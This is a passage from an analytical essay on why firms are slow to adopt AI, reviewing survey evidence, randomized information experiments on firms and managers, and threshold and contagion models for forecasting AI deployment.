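Some firms cite cost. One small business told the Federal Reserve that it would like to try AI for marketing but found it too expensive. Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues note that many tools have free versions, but could not tell whether such firms didn't know this or had found the free versions inadequate. A small medical practice had what sounds like a sensible reason for refusing. It wanted a tool that complied with HIPAA, the American law on patient privacy, and found that most were priced for large organisations.

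Privacy rules led some healthcare businesses to avoid AI altogether and others to use it only for marketing, but some still used it to write up patient notes. The cautious ones may have riskier records or stricter professional duties, or they may have misread the law. An architecture practice told DSIT's interviewers that it didn't know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. If the law really is unclear, the practice's concern reflects caution as well as a lack of information.

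A firm that cites a lack of "skills" may have nobody who can install the system it wants, or it may not know which products exist. At a large Welsh retailer interviewed by DSIT, even the person who knew most about AI did not know what was available. Hiring an engineer would help with the first problem, while a reliable buying guide might be enough for the second.

Worries about accuracy don't necessarily stop firms from using AI, either. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, 46% of small businesses that already used AI named accuracy as a challenge, making it the most common one.

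### Blame and staff resistance

Bonney and colleagues describe the ten reasons on the 2024 Census list, none of which concerns conflict inside the firm. A manager who fears being blamed for a failed AI project would have to choose "Other" or a more acceptable reason, such as privacy.

Tse and Karimov, drawing on their work with clients, think this fear is one reason companies adopt AI slowly. They describe assessment teams that agree a product is good but have few members willing to take personal responsibility for buying it. The company gets most of the gain if the product works, while the person who recommended it takes the blame if it fails.

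Suppose an AI system would earn an insurer $1 million if it works and cost it $500,000 if it fails. The insurer should buy it if the chance of success is above 33%. The manager who decides would get a $10,000 bonus for a success but lose a promotion worth $100,000 after a failure. The manager therefore gains from buying only if the chance of success is above 91%. A system with an 80% chance of success would be worth $700,000 to the insurer on average, but the manager would still turn it down.

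Tse and Karimov offer no data, so it is hard to say how common this is. They also describe companies whose own data scientists had built a model that was right 60% of the time when it needed to be right 80%. The companies then doubted a vendor whose model reached 85%. Their doubt might have been reasonable, since vendors exaggerate, or it might have protected the scientists from an awkward comparison.

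Firms in the ONS survey seldom named employee concerns as a barrier, but employees do report reluctance to use AI. A Gallup poll found that among workers who didn't use the AI their employers made available, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, and 43% had concerns about privacy, security or compliance. Both findings can be true because a firm that has bought AI counts as an adopter even if half its staff ignore it. Staff resistance may therefore reduce use within firms more than it reduces the number of firms that adopt AI.

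Some of those employees may be right, as Alibaba's best customer service agents were, while others may be protecting their pay, like the leather cutters in Sialkot. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to question staff and managers separately, because the person who answers on the firm's behalf may be the one blocking adoption. The researcher would then need to test the AI on their work.

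## Does telling firms the facts change whether they adopt AI?

To learn whether accurate information would change a firm's mind about AI, researchers can run an *information experiment*, which is a more direct test than asking the firm why it doesn't use AI. They give a fact to randomly chosen participants, then compare their later beliefs and actions with those of the other participants. Economists have run at least eight such experiments on AI. Participants changed their beliefs in most of them and their plans in some, but only two found that firms went on to use AI more.

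### Facts about what AI can do

For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could plausibly save time. They showed experts' estimates of how much time it would save on the workers' own job tasks to a randomly chosen group. The estimates shifted workers' beliefs but had a limited effect on whether they used ChatGPT, according to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Who uses ChatGPT?* (2024).

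Many of the workers may not have needed convincing. Half had already used ChatGPT, and the published version, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), reports that on average they thought it could halve the time for about a third of their tasks. Employer restrictions or a need for training often held them back.

Managers reacted in much the same way to good news about AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on productivity gains from AI, another summarised evidence that AI could displace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' plans to adopt AI or argue for it. The experiment was large enough to rule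 out an effect above 0.2 standard deviations, which would have put about 58% of viewers above the neutral group's average instead of 50%. The video did make managers whose teams used AI little keener to argue for it, but over 70% of the whole sample had felt positive about AI from the start.

The video about displacement had a much larger effect, lowering plans to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three viewers fell below the neutral group's average. This would be odd if managers cared only about profit, because a system that can do more of the staff's work should save the firm more money. The managers may have been thinking of their teams or themselves. They also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI after watching. Whatever the reason, accurate information can reduce intended adoption without showing that AI is less profitable.

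Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, told German tax advisers how much of their profession's work a computer could already do. A research institute of the German employment agency had put the share of automatable core tasks at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Most respondents had guessed too low, and they raised their estimates, particularly for the clerks and assistants. They also became more likely to say they would train staff and adopt AI. They didn't change their hiring plans or, according to a database of job advertisements, the number of vacancies they posted.

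The tax advisers may have been less wrong than this suggests. The institute counts a task as automatable if a computer could do it fully with current technology, and it gives every core task equal weight. A clerk scores 100% because software exists for bookkeeping, payroll and the other listed tasks, and much of that software is older than generative AI. An adviser who estimated 60% may have been thinking of what the software can do in practice, when a client brings in disorganized receipts.

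### An experiment that followed firms for a year

Most of these studies gave people information and shortly afterward measured what they said they would do. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) returned to German firms a year later. The registered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), was to divide about 6,000 firms into three equal groups in June 2024. One group would hear about recent studies that had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI. Another would learn how many firms in its industry used AI, and the third would get no information.

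Both kinds of information led firms to expect more from AI. A year later, they had also raised adoption among firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This makes sense, because information is unlikely to change a firm's decision if it reaches only an employee with no say in it. But the result comes from only part of the sample. The public part of the registration doesn't mention a comparison by authority, and the analysis plan is private, so outsiders can't check whether Menkhoff chose this comparison in advance.

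German firms were already adopting AI quickly at the time. The ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that 27% of companies used it, up from 13.3% a year earlier. A difference between the informed firms and the control group after one year could therefore mean that the information led firms to adopt AI that otherwise wouldn't have, or only that some firms started a few months sooner. A second follow-up could distinguish between the two, because the control group would catch up if the information had only sped up adoption.

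The industry figures that firms received came from a survey a year earlier. Because of the doubling, they were probably about half the current rate on average. A firm that had guessed 25% for its industry could have been nearly right and still have received a lower number.

### Facts about competitors

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment in the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the main questions in early 2025. Each guessed what share of firms of similar size in its sector used AI or robots. Half of the firms then learned the actual share from the previous year's survey. On average, firms had guessed 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93% were at least 2.5 points too low.

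These misjudgements were measured only in the control group because about 95% of respondents used a version of the survey that let them go back and change their guess after reading the answer, and some apparently did. For comparisons that needed a starting belief from every firm, Cullen and colleagues predicted it from the firm's characteristics.

Firms that got the information raised their forecast of competitors' AI use in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. The table shows the effect on their own plans, with intervals calculated from the study's published estimates and significance levels.

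| Plans to use by 2027 | Control group | Effect of the information (points) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 | +1.6 to +11.8 |
| Predictive AI (forecasting and classifying) | 48.1% | +2.1 | −3.2 to +7.4 |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 | −5.5 to +5.1 |

Only the effect on robots is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.029. If the information had no effect on anything, three independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about one time in 12. The contrast between robots and AI is also uncertain. The estimates for robots and generative AI differ by 6.9 points, with a margin of error of nearly nine points if they are independent, though the true margin is probably smaller because the same firms answered both questions. The contrast is clearer in the half of the sample that had underestimated their competitors most, where plans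 for robots rose by 11.2 points, predictive AI by 0.2 and generative AI by 1.8.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms are less likely to copy their rivals when the technology is new and the rivals are mostly experimenting. The information given to firms also combined AI and robots in one number. A metalworking firm told that half its competitors used "AI or robots" might reasonably have thought mainly of robots, which 46% of firms in its sector had.

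In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues avoided that problem by asking only about AI. They ran their experiment in a European Central Bank survey of 3,316 firms in 12 countries at the end of 2025. Half of the firms learned what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The information raised firms' forecasts of AI investment by competitors at home by 4.3 points. It also raised the share of their own investment they planned to spend on AI over the next year from 8.33% to 10.13%.

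This is the most precise result on AI plans, with a margin of error of about one point either way, but it concerns depth of use more than adoption. In the control group, 78% of firms already planned to spend something on AI, and Baumann and colleagues found no significant effect on whether a firm planned to spend anything. Their result on this yes-or-no question therefore agrees with the Italian experiment's.

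Another possible explanation for the rise in planned spending is that people's answers tend to move towards numbers they have just heard. The interviewer read out two percentages, often 20% or more, soon before asking the firm for a percentage of its own. Two findings count against this. Firms that had overestimated their domestic competitors lowered their plans when they heard the domestic figure, and beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect, although the interviewer had read out a foreign figure too.

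### Facts about where to use AI

The largest effects come from *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 startups that gave some of them more practical information: how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This prompted those startups to look for uses in more parts of the business. They found 44% more uses than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

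An average of 1.9 times is a poor guide to the typical firm here, because the gains were largest at the top. For example, if 100 startups each earn $100,000 and ten of them grow to $1 million while the other 90 stay where they are, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its old level. Fast-growing startups are also unusually free to reorganise, whereas a 30-year-old insurer might find the same examples interesting but not change how it works.

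Still, this result fits the most common reason firms give for not using AI, which is that they have no use for it. An owner who can't think of a use learns little from hearing that AI raises productivity by 15% or that 40% of competitors use it. An example from a similar business, such as drafting replies to late-paying customers, gives the owner something to try.

### Persuading is different from correcting

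Favourable studies of AI might persuade any firm to adopt it, including one whose expectations were already accurate or too high. So if a firm starts using AI after a researcher tells it about such studies, that doesn't show the firm had been too pessimistic about AI.

Correction should leave a recognisable pattern. Suppose one firm expects AI to raise its productivity by 10% and another expects 25%, each with a standard deviation of six points. Both then see equally precise evidence that the gain is 16%. In the standard model of learning, each firm moves halfway to the evidence, so the first rises to 13% and the second falls to 20.5%. Both also become more certain, because

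new variance = 1 / (1/variance of old belief + 1/variance of evidence)

which is always smaller than the old variance. Here the standard deviation falls from six points to about 4.2.

Menkhoff found that expectations rose among firms across the whole range of starting beliefs, but that firms became no more certain. The information seems to have encouraged firms more than it corrected them. Their response could still be reasonable if the studies made them realise that the gains might be larger than they had imagined, since such a surprise can raise an estimate without reducing doubt. But in that case we can say only that the firms that adopted AI had become more hopeful, not that they had been making a mistake.

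The European Central Bank's experiment shows the expected pattern much better. Firms that had guessed too low raised their forecasts, firms that had guessed too high lowered them, and each group's spending plans moved in the same direction as its forecasts. Firms evidently treated the figure as information rather than as encouragement to use AI.

The choice of facts matters too. A researcher who told firms only about trials in which AI failed to help could probably reduce adoption, even if every statement were true. Merritt and colleagues' two videos both summarized research accurately, but drew different reactions from the same kind of audience. An experiment to test whether firms underrate AI would have to give them a balanced account of the evidence, including the failures, and see whether adoption rises or falls.

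### Why firms might not respond

When information has no effect, the firms may already have known what they needed to know. But there are at least four other possibilities.

The Italian firms may not have believed the new figure. Cullen and colleagues estimate that the firms gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own guess a weight of 0.74. A firm that had guessed 15% and then learned that the figure was 40% would raise its estimate to only 21.5%. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the weight on the new information was 0.35. People in Japan responded far less when the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, gave them experts' forecasts of how many jobs AI would replace within a year. They raised their own forecasts by about 0.03 points for each percentage point by which they had fallen short of the experts' forecasts.

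The Italian firms' forecasts of their competitors' AI use are hard to reconcile with their own plans. In the control group, 52% of firms planned to use generative AI by 2027, but firms in that group expected only about 19% of their competitors to be using any AI or robots by then. Even firms that had received the information forecast 27.4%. Perhaps firms consider themselves more modern than their rivals, or count small experiments as "use" for themselves but not for competitors.

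A second possibility is that something else prevents workers from using AI. If a Danish worker's employer has blocked ChatGPT, learning how much time it saves won't get the worker to use it in the office. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that chatbots have since become part of everyday white-collar work in Denmark. Many of the workers who ignored the experts' estimates were therefore presumably not opposed to using chatbots. The study can't separate the effect of looser rules from that of better tools.

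The information may also have reached the wrong person, which would explain why authority mattered in Germany. Or the study may have been too small, just as the Italian study was too small to detect modest effects on AI plans.

*Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)*, a trial registered by Giuntella and colleagues (2026), is designed to separate missing information from doubts about whether AI is allowed. Some workers read that AI raises productivity, some read that they are free to use it in the task that follows, some read both, and some read neither. The researchers then observe who uses AI. With the planned 1,000 participants, they could reliably detect a difference of about nine points for either message. They could reliably detect whether one message works better when combined with the other only if the difference were nearly 13 points.

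### What competitors can and can't tell a firm

Another problem with information about competitors is that it is weak evidence of whether AI would be profitable for the firm that receives it. Suppose AI is profitable for either 60% or 20% of the firms in an industry, and a dental supplier thinks the two cases equally likely. With no other information, it estimates a 40% chance that AI would be profitable for its own business. It then learns that far more competitors use AI than it had thought, which is twice as likely in the 60% case as in the 20% case. The chance of the 60% case rises to two thirds, but the chance that AI would be profitable for the supplier rises only to about 47%.

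A test on the supplier's own orders would be more informative. If the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether AI pays or not, a good result would raise the chance that AI pays from 40% to about 86%. Competitors' choices are even less informative if the competitors have been copying each other, because 50 adopters may then reflect only a handful of independent judgements.

A firm may also adopt AI in response to competitors without learning anything about its own returns. If it learns that a rival can use AI to answer customers at midnight, it may feel obliged to do the same. Under the definitions used here, its earlier failure to adopt could still be an information failure, because knowing about the rival would change what it does. But the firm would have been mistaken about the market, and might still have been right about how AI affects its own productivity.

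The two experiments on competitors give conflicting evidence about which motive is stronger. Fear of falling behind should matter most where many firms compete. In Baumann and colleagues' European data, firms responded more strongly to domestic competitors in less concentrated markets, but in Cullen and colleagues' Italian data, the response to information about robots was somewhat larger in more concentrated ones. None of the Italian differences is statistically significant, and a statistical weakness in one of the European subgroups makes that comparison unreliable, so the question is still open.

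### Which adoption rate is true?

Cullen and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues both describe firms as underestimating the true rate of AI adoption, but the rate used as the truth depends on the survey. Together, the two studies report four adoption rates for Italy in 2025.

| Survey | What it counts | Rate for Italy |
|---|---|---|
| EU survey of technology use | Firms with 10 or more employees that have adopted AI | 8.2% |
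| European Central Bank, mid-2025 | Firms that had invested in AI by June | 19% |
| Bank of Italy, early 2025 | Firms with 20 or more employees that use AI, even experimentally | About 27% |
| European Central Bank, end of 2025 | Firms that report any use, even very infrequent | 51% |

If an Italian manager guesses that 15% of firms use AI, the guess is far below the Bank of Italy's figure and nearly double the EU's. As with the American surveys, the two figures differ partly because of firm size and what each survey counts as use. Managers also have to decide what counts when they guess, so one who counts two rivals with serious AI projects but not a third whose secretary uses a chatbot isn't obviously misinformed.

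The 24.6-point error in Italy has a further weakness. Cullen and colleagues asked how many similar firms were *currently using* AI or robots, but compared the answers with a figure that also counted firms that had planned to introduce them by the end of 2024. They point out that this deadline had passed by the time of the experiment, and that adoption had probably kept growing. But some of those firms will not have carried out their plans.

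The figures given to individual firms were even less precise. Baumann and colleagues divided the earlier survey into 96 groups by country, sector and size, with an average of 56 firms in each. For a group of that size with a rate of 28%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The smallest group had three firms, so its investment rate was almost certainly zero, a third, two thirds or 100%. These errors should largely cancel out in the average across all firms, but some firms probably replaced a decent guess with a worse one.

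The size of the average error is uncertain too. Baumann and colleagues report in their main text that firms underestimated adoption among domestic competitors by 14 points, but in their summary they put the error at more than 20. The lower figure better fits firms' average guess of about 16% and the measured rate of about 28%.

The experiments still show that firms had something to learn about what the survey would find, since they changed their forecasts when they received a figure. But the claim that "firms underestimate AI adoption by 25 points" is much stronger than the evidence supports.

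### How much of the gap could information close?

In the Italian control group, about 48 firms in 100 had no plans to use generative AI by 2027. The best estimate is that telling these firms about their competitors would change none of their plans. The top of the confidence interval is five firms, or roughly one in nine. For predictive AI, about 52 firms in 100 had no plans. The best estimate is that two of them would change their plans, and the top of the interval is seven.

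Those limits apply to information that firms only partly believed. If firms had believed it completely and changed their plans in proportion, the effects would be nearly four times as large, and the upper limit for generative AI would be about 20 of the 48 firms. That number depends on two generous assumptions, though, and the best estimate would still be zero.

In the Bank of Italy's data, the share of firms using AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, though a change in the questions may account for some of this. Even the five-point upper limit for generative AI would equal only about four months of growth at that rate.

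In the European Central Bank's experiment, planned AI spending rose by more than a fifth after firms heard a message that takes half a minute to read out. If firms carried out these plans, information could noticeably increase how deeply existing adopters use AI. But a firm that says it plans to spend 10% of next year's investment on AI is not bound to do so. Cullen and colleagues' registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, provides for asking some of the Italian firms again after 12 months, which would show how many did what they said. Brüll and colleagues report that firms in Menkhoff's data generally carried out their plans to adopt AI, which gives some reason to expect that many firms will do so here too. However, plans that a firm makes just after hearing an encouraging statistic may be less durable than plans it made by itself.

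General facts about AI therefore seem to close only a small part of the gap between adopters and non-adopters. Information failure could still explain more of it, because the startups, which learned about specific uses, responded much more strongly than firms that learned averages, and no experiment has yet given firms the fact that matters most to them.

### The missing experiment

Most of the trials registered so far do not test the effect of telling firms what AI would do for their own work, after all costs. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms’ Reactions to Information about Workers’ AI Acceptance*, plan to survey up to 4,000 managers, tell half of them how workers in their sector feel about AI, and check later what the firms did. Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs*, will measure what entrepreneurs would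 pay for AI after learning about its capabilities, then whether they use it and how their businesses perform. Both trials improve on measuring only stated plans, but the information they provide is still about workers or AI in general.

A better test could start with 600 firms that don't use AI for some frequent task, such as answering customers' emails. Each firm would first estimate how much AI would save it. Researchers would then run the same trial at every firm, using an up-to-date AI system and trained staff, and randomly choosing which emails go to the AI. They would subtract the cost of checking and correcting the AI's work from any savings. Half of the firms, chosen at random, would get their own results immediately, and the rest a year later.

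It is important that every firm runs the trial, because staff learn from using a system even if nobody tells them the results. The Indonesian seaweed farmers, for instance, took part in trials on their own plots before they saw a table of the results. Researchers would also know the results of firms still waiting for theirs, so they could compare firms with equally good results, only some of which had seen them.

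If firms that learn of a good result adopt AI more often, their earlier refusal was at least partly an information failure. If they believe the result and still don't adopt, something other than a lack of information stopped them. If most firms lose money on AI, they were right to decline, whatever they believed about their competitors. The experiment could also show that some firms were too optimistic, and accurate results would then make them less likely to adopt.

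With about 290 firms in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 20% to 30%. Comparing only firms with good results would require a larger sample, perhaps twice as large if half of the firms had good results. At $5,000 each, trials at 600 firms would cost $3 million. Measuring each firm's return precisely enough is the harder problem. Even a few hundred tasks can leave a wide margin of error, as they did in METR's programming trial, so the experiment would work best for jobs that a firm does thousands of times a year. No trial of reasonable length could give a clear answer for a firm that does ten large and very different projects a year.

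## What does each explanation imply for forecasts of AI deployment?

A *deployment forecast* predicts how much people will use AI in real work by a given date, rather than what AI will be able to do by then. If firms hold back only because AI isn't yet profitable for them, deployment should follow advances in the technology, because each improvement makes AI profitable for more firms. If they hold back because they lack information, deployment should depend on how fast that information spreads, and it could keep rising for years even if AI stopped improving.

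### Adoption when AI becomes good enough

In a *threshold model*, each firm has its own bar, set by the reliability it needs and the price it can afford, and it adopts once AI passes that bar. We can combine the quality and price of AI into one score, *x*, which rises over time. If *F*(*x*) is the share of firms whose bar is no higher than *x*, the share that have adopted by time *t* is

*A*(*t*) = *F*(*x*(*t*))

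The speed of adoption depends on how fast the score rises and how many firms have bars near the current score. Adoption can therefore jump while AI improves steadily, or stall while AI improves quickly if few firms have bars in the range the score is passing through. METR's time horizons suggest that AI is improving quickly now.

The highest error rate a firm can accept from AI can vary widely between businesses. If a check costs $5, the wholesaler in the earlier example could accept 15 errors in 100 invoices, while the customs broker could accept only 15 in 10,000 declarations. If AI's error rate halved every year, the broker would adopt more than six and a half years after the wholesaler. But a thousand wholesalers with similar invoices might all adopt within a few months of each other.

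In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to computer vision, AI that interprets images. For each task that a computer vision system could do, they compared the cost of building and running the system with the wages it would save. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Across the American economy, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks that would have been cheaper to automate.

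That estimate is out of date because it was based on the assumption that somebody had to develop a system for each use. A bakery can now send a photograph of its flour to a general AI model for a fraction of a cent, although it still needs a camera in the right place and somebody to act on the answer. Much of the fixed cost has disappeared, so many of those tasks may have become worth automating even though the bakeries themselves haven't changed.

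### Adoption when news spreads

In a *contagion model*, a firm adopts after hearing about AI from a firm that uses it. If a share *A* of firms use AI, that is also the chance that a randomly chosen business contact uses it. Non-users, who make up 1 − *A* of all firms, therefore convert at a rate proportional to *A*, and adoption grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *βA*(1 − *A*)

where *β* measures how often firms talk to each other and how persuasive they are. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to spread the news, and slow at the end because there are few firms left to convert. The result is a logistic curve like the one Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with a ceiling of 100%.

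The curve is easiest to work with as odds, *A*/(1 − *A*), the number of users for each non-user. The odds grow by the same percentage every year:

odds at time *t* = starting odds × e^(*βt*)

### A forecast from the Census figures

The Census Bureau asked firms the same question in 24 surveys between November 2025 and early October 2026. In the series kept by Kent Applied, adoption was 17.3% in the first survey and 24.6% in the last, so the number of users per 100 non-users rose from 20.9 to 32.6 in 322 days, or 0.88 years. (The Census Bureau's own article gives 19.8% for the survey it collected up to May 3, which matches the series.) That gives

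*β* = ln(32.6 / 20.9) / 0.88 ≈ 0.50 a year

On this curve, half of all firms will be using AI by December 2028, because going from 32.6 to 100 users per 100 non-users takes another ln(100 / 32.6) / 0.50 ≈ 2.2 years. The curve passes 35% in October 2027 and 90% in the spring of 2033. Fitting it to all 24 surveys instead of only the first and last moves the 50% date to early 2029.

The bureau's older, narrower question gives almost the same growth rate. By Tabarrok's figures, that measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which implies a *β* of roughly 0.5. Across both questions, then, the odds have grown at a fairly steady rate for three years.

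The estimates have been less steady within the past year. The first 12 surveys give a *β* of 0.39 and a 50% date in late 2029, while the last 12 give 0.65 and mid-2028. A contagion model with a fixed *β* doesn't predict such a change, though one year of surveys is a short record.

The formula also assumes that every firm will adopt eventually. If at most 60% of firms ever adopt, a curve fitted to the same first and last figures reaches 50% a year later, in December 2029. If at most 40% do, it never reaches 50%. A limit that low looks unlikely, because growth should then have slowed once adoption passed 20%, but it sped up.

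The date also depends on the measure. Willison's averages for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. At that pace, they would pass 50% in the spring of 2027. Extrapolating the same way gives no date for depth of use, because weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work have not been rising.

### The same past with two different futures

The threshold model can produce the same figures up to October 2026 and almost any figures after that. Suppose AI's score was 100 in November 2025 and rises by one point a month. The table shows two invented distributions of thresholds across 1,000 firms.

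| Score the firm requires | When AI reaches it | Firms, if many bars are close together | Firms, if bars are spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | By November 2025 | 173 | 173 |
| 101 to 111 | By October 2026 | 73 | 73 |
| 112 to 123 | By October 2027 | 300 | 30 |
| 124 to 135 | By October 2028 | 100 | 30 |
| Over 135 | Later | 354 | 694 |

Adoption rises from 17.3% to 24.6% in both cases. In the first, hundreds of small offices might be waiting for AI that can handle their expense claims without help, and adoption passes 50% in August 2027. In the second, 30 firms adopt each year, and at that rate adoption doesn't reach 50% until spring 2035. Because the past figures are identical, a forecaster couldn't use them to tell which case applied and would have to ask firms what they are waiting for.

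Even a perfect logistic curve wouldn't prove that news was spreading. Suppose the bars follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the logistic distribution) with spread *s*, and AI's score rises by *c* points a year. Adoption is then

*A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*(*t* − *t*₅₀)/*s*))

where *t*₅₀ is the date when half of all firms have adopted. This is exactly the contagion curve with *β* = *c*/*s*, although no firm in this model has ever spoken to another. The steady growth since 2023 fits both accounts.

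### A model with both

Real firms need AI to be worth using and also need to know that it is. A mixed model lets news spread only among the firms for which AI now pays:

d*A*/d*t* = *βA*(*F*(*x*(*t*)) − *A*)

The gap *F* − *A* is the share of firms that would gain from AI but don't yet know it. If every firm learned the facts tomorrow, adoption would rise to *F*.

Current growth doesn't show how large the gap is. Between early May and early October, adoption rose at about 12 percentage points a year. The model can produce that rate with either a small gap that news closes quickly or a large gap that news closes slowly.

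| | AI pays for 30% of firms | AI pays for 60% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| *β* needed to match current growth | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Firms in 100 that would gain but don't use AI | 5 | 35 |
| Adoption in October 2028 if AI stops improving | 30% | 47% |

If slow adoption is rational caution, forecasters should track improvements in the technology. If it is an information failure, many profitable uses are already available, and a good trade magazine might increase adoption more over the next two years than a better model would.

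The mixed model leaves out other obstacles. It treats the insurer whose claims manager blocks AI as a firm with a very high bar, but a better AI model or more news might not change the manager's mind. Such a firm might adopt AI only when the manager retires or competitors start taking its customers.

### Observations that would separate the models

| Observation | If adoption follows thresholds | If adoption follows news |
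|---|---|---|
| AI suddenly gets much better or cheaper | Adoption jumps if many bars are close together | The pace changes little |
| AI stops improving | Growth stops | Growth continues |
| Which firms adopt next | Those with similar work, wherever they are | Those whose suppliers, customers or neighbours use AI |
| Firms learn what AI would do for them | Little changes | Adoption jumps |
| Firms predict their own use | They can see adoption coming | Adoption exceeds their plans |

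Some of these observations would fit either explanation. A major model release brings headlines as well as better AI, so either could cause a jump in adoption afterwards. A price cut that gets little publicity would be a cleaner test. Neighbouring firms also tend to resemble each other, so if ten veterinary practices in one town all adopt AI in the same spring, they may have talked to each other, or the same product may have suited them all. If firms in unrelated trades adopted AI soon after others in their office building, that would be stronger evidence that they had learned from each other.

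The acceleration during 2026 slightly favours the threshold explanation, because AI improved a great deal while *β* should have stayed the same. But users may also have had better experiences to tell others about.

### Can firms predict their own use?

The last row of the table has the most data because the Census Bureau asks firms both whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the two sets of answers from 2023 to 2026. Expectations were too high at first, then briefly too low, and more recently close to actual use.

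According to TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%. Since the share was only about 4%, the shortfall was roughly half a percentage point. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a more accurate forecast from the beginning of 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months and about 9% were using it at the end of June. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

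*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that firms' forecasts of their AI use had an average error within two percentage points. But under the old survey question, adoption typically rose by only about 1.6 points in six months, so a forecast of no change would often have been just as accurate. The errors also varied greatly by industry, and firms in finance and in professional and technical services were still underestimating growth in their AI use at the end of 2025.

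Firms seem to have underestimated their future AI use again since then. In the Census Bureau's surveys from mid-December to early May, no more than about 23% expected to be using AI within six months. In the two weeks to November 1, 25.0% said they were using it, though by then the question had changed to "Super Intelligence".

Still, firms foresaw most of the growth. Bonney and colleagues report that adoption was 18% last winter and that firms expected it to reach 22% within six months. By July it was close to 22%. Many new adopters must therefore have known about AI and planned to use it well before they did. This conflicts with the simplest contagion model, since a firm can't plan to adopt AI before hearing about it. Firms' forecasts have been too low since May, which fits contagion better, but this would also happen if AI improved faster than firms had expected.

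National totals can hide large errors in individual firms' forecasts. If 20 firms in 100 expect to use AI and 21 end up doing so, ten of the 20 may have dropped their plans while 11 others adopted it unexpectedly. A researcher would need to follow the same firms over time to find out.

A firm can also predict its own behaviour accurately and still be misinformed about AI. A roofer who wrongly thinks quoting software costs $500 a month will correctly predict that he won't buy it. Comparing firms' expected and actual AI use therefore tests only whether they know their own plans. The early overestimates are a little more informative, because they suggest that some firms found AI harder to put to use than they had expected. Highfill and Samuels consider the results consistent with firms learning to judge their own uses of AI, but they want a longer series before calling it a trend.

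They also compared firms' reasons for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity tended to grow faster than in other industries. But where they wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly by the same comparison. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show whether the firms that adopted AI got what they wanted. The evidence that firms can predict what AI will do for them is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they can predict whether they will use it. This is one reason to be careful with the three-year predictions that Yotzov and colleagues collected from executives.

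### "Missing capabilities"

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that large companies had not transformed their work with AI because the models lacked some basic abilities, especially learning on the job, which made it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He rejected the explanation that managers were "too stodgy".

Six months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he called the idea that technology simply takes time to spread "cope" for those missing capabilities. He borrowed part of his argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled immigrants quickly find useful work in a new economy, so an AI system with the same abilities should too. It should even be easier to bring in than a person, since it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person also risks choosing a bad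 employee, while a firm could make as many copies as it liked of an AI system that had proved itself. If AI could do the work that companies routinely hire people to do, he argued, they would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it. They were spending vastly less, so he concluded that it couldn't.

One of Patel's examples concerns a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher tells her that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel replies that nobody would find it worthwhile to train one model for this laboratory's slides, another for the next laboratory's, and so on through every small task in a working day. The bakery had the same problem. Human workers are valuable because they pick up such tasks without a special training programme.

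In this threshold model, AI becomes able to replace most whole jobs at about the same point, when it can learn as an employee does. The model predicts little change in deployment before that point and a very large jump after it.

The argument persuasively explains why AI hasn't taken over whole jobs, but it explains much less about why people don't use AI for tasks it can already do. AI doesn't need to learn on the job to draft overdue-payment reminders, for example. Nearly four in ten workers who read documents for technical information don't regularly use AI for it, even though others use it for the same task.

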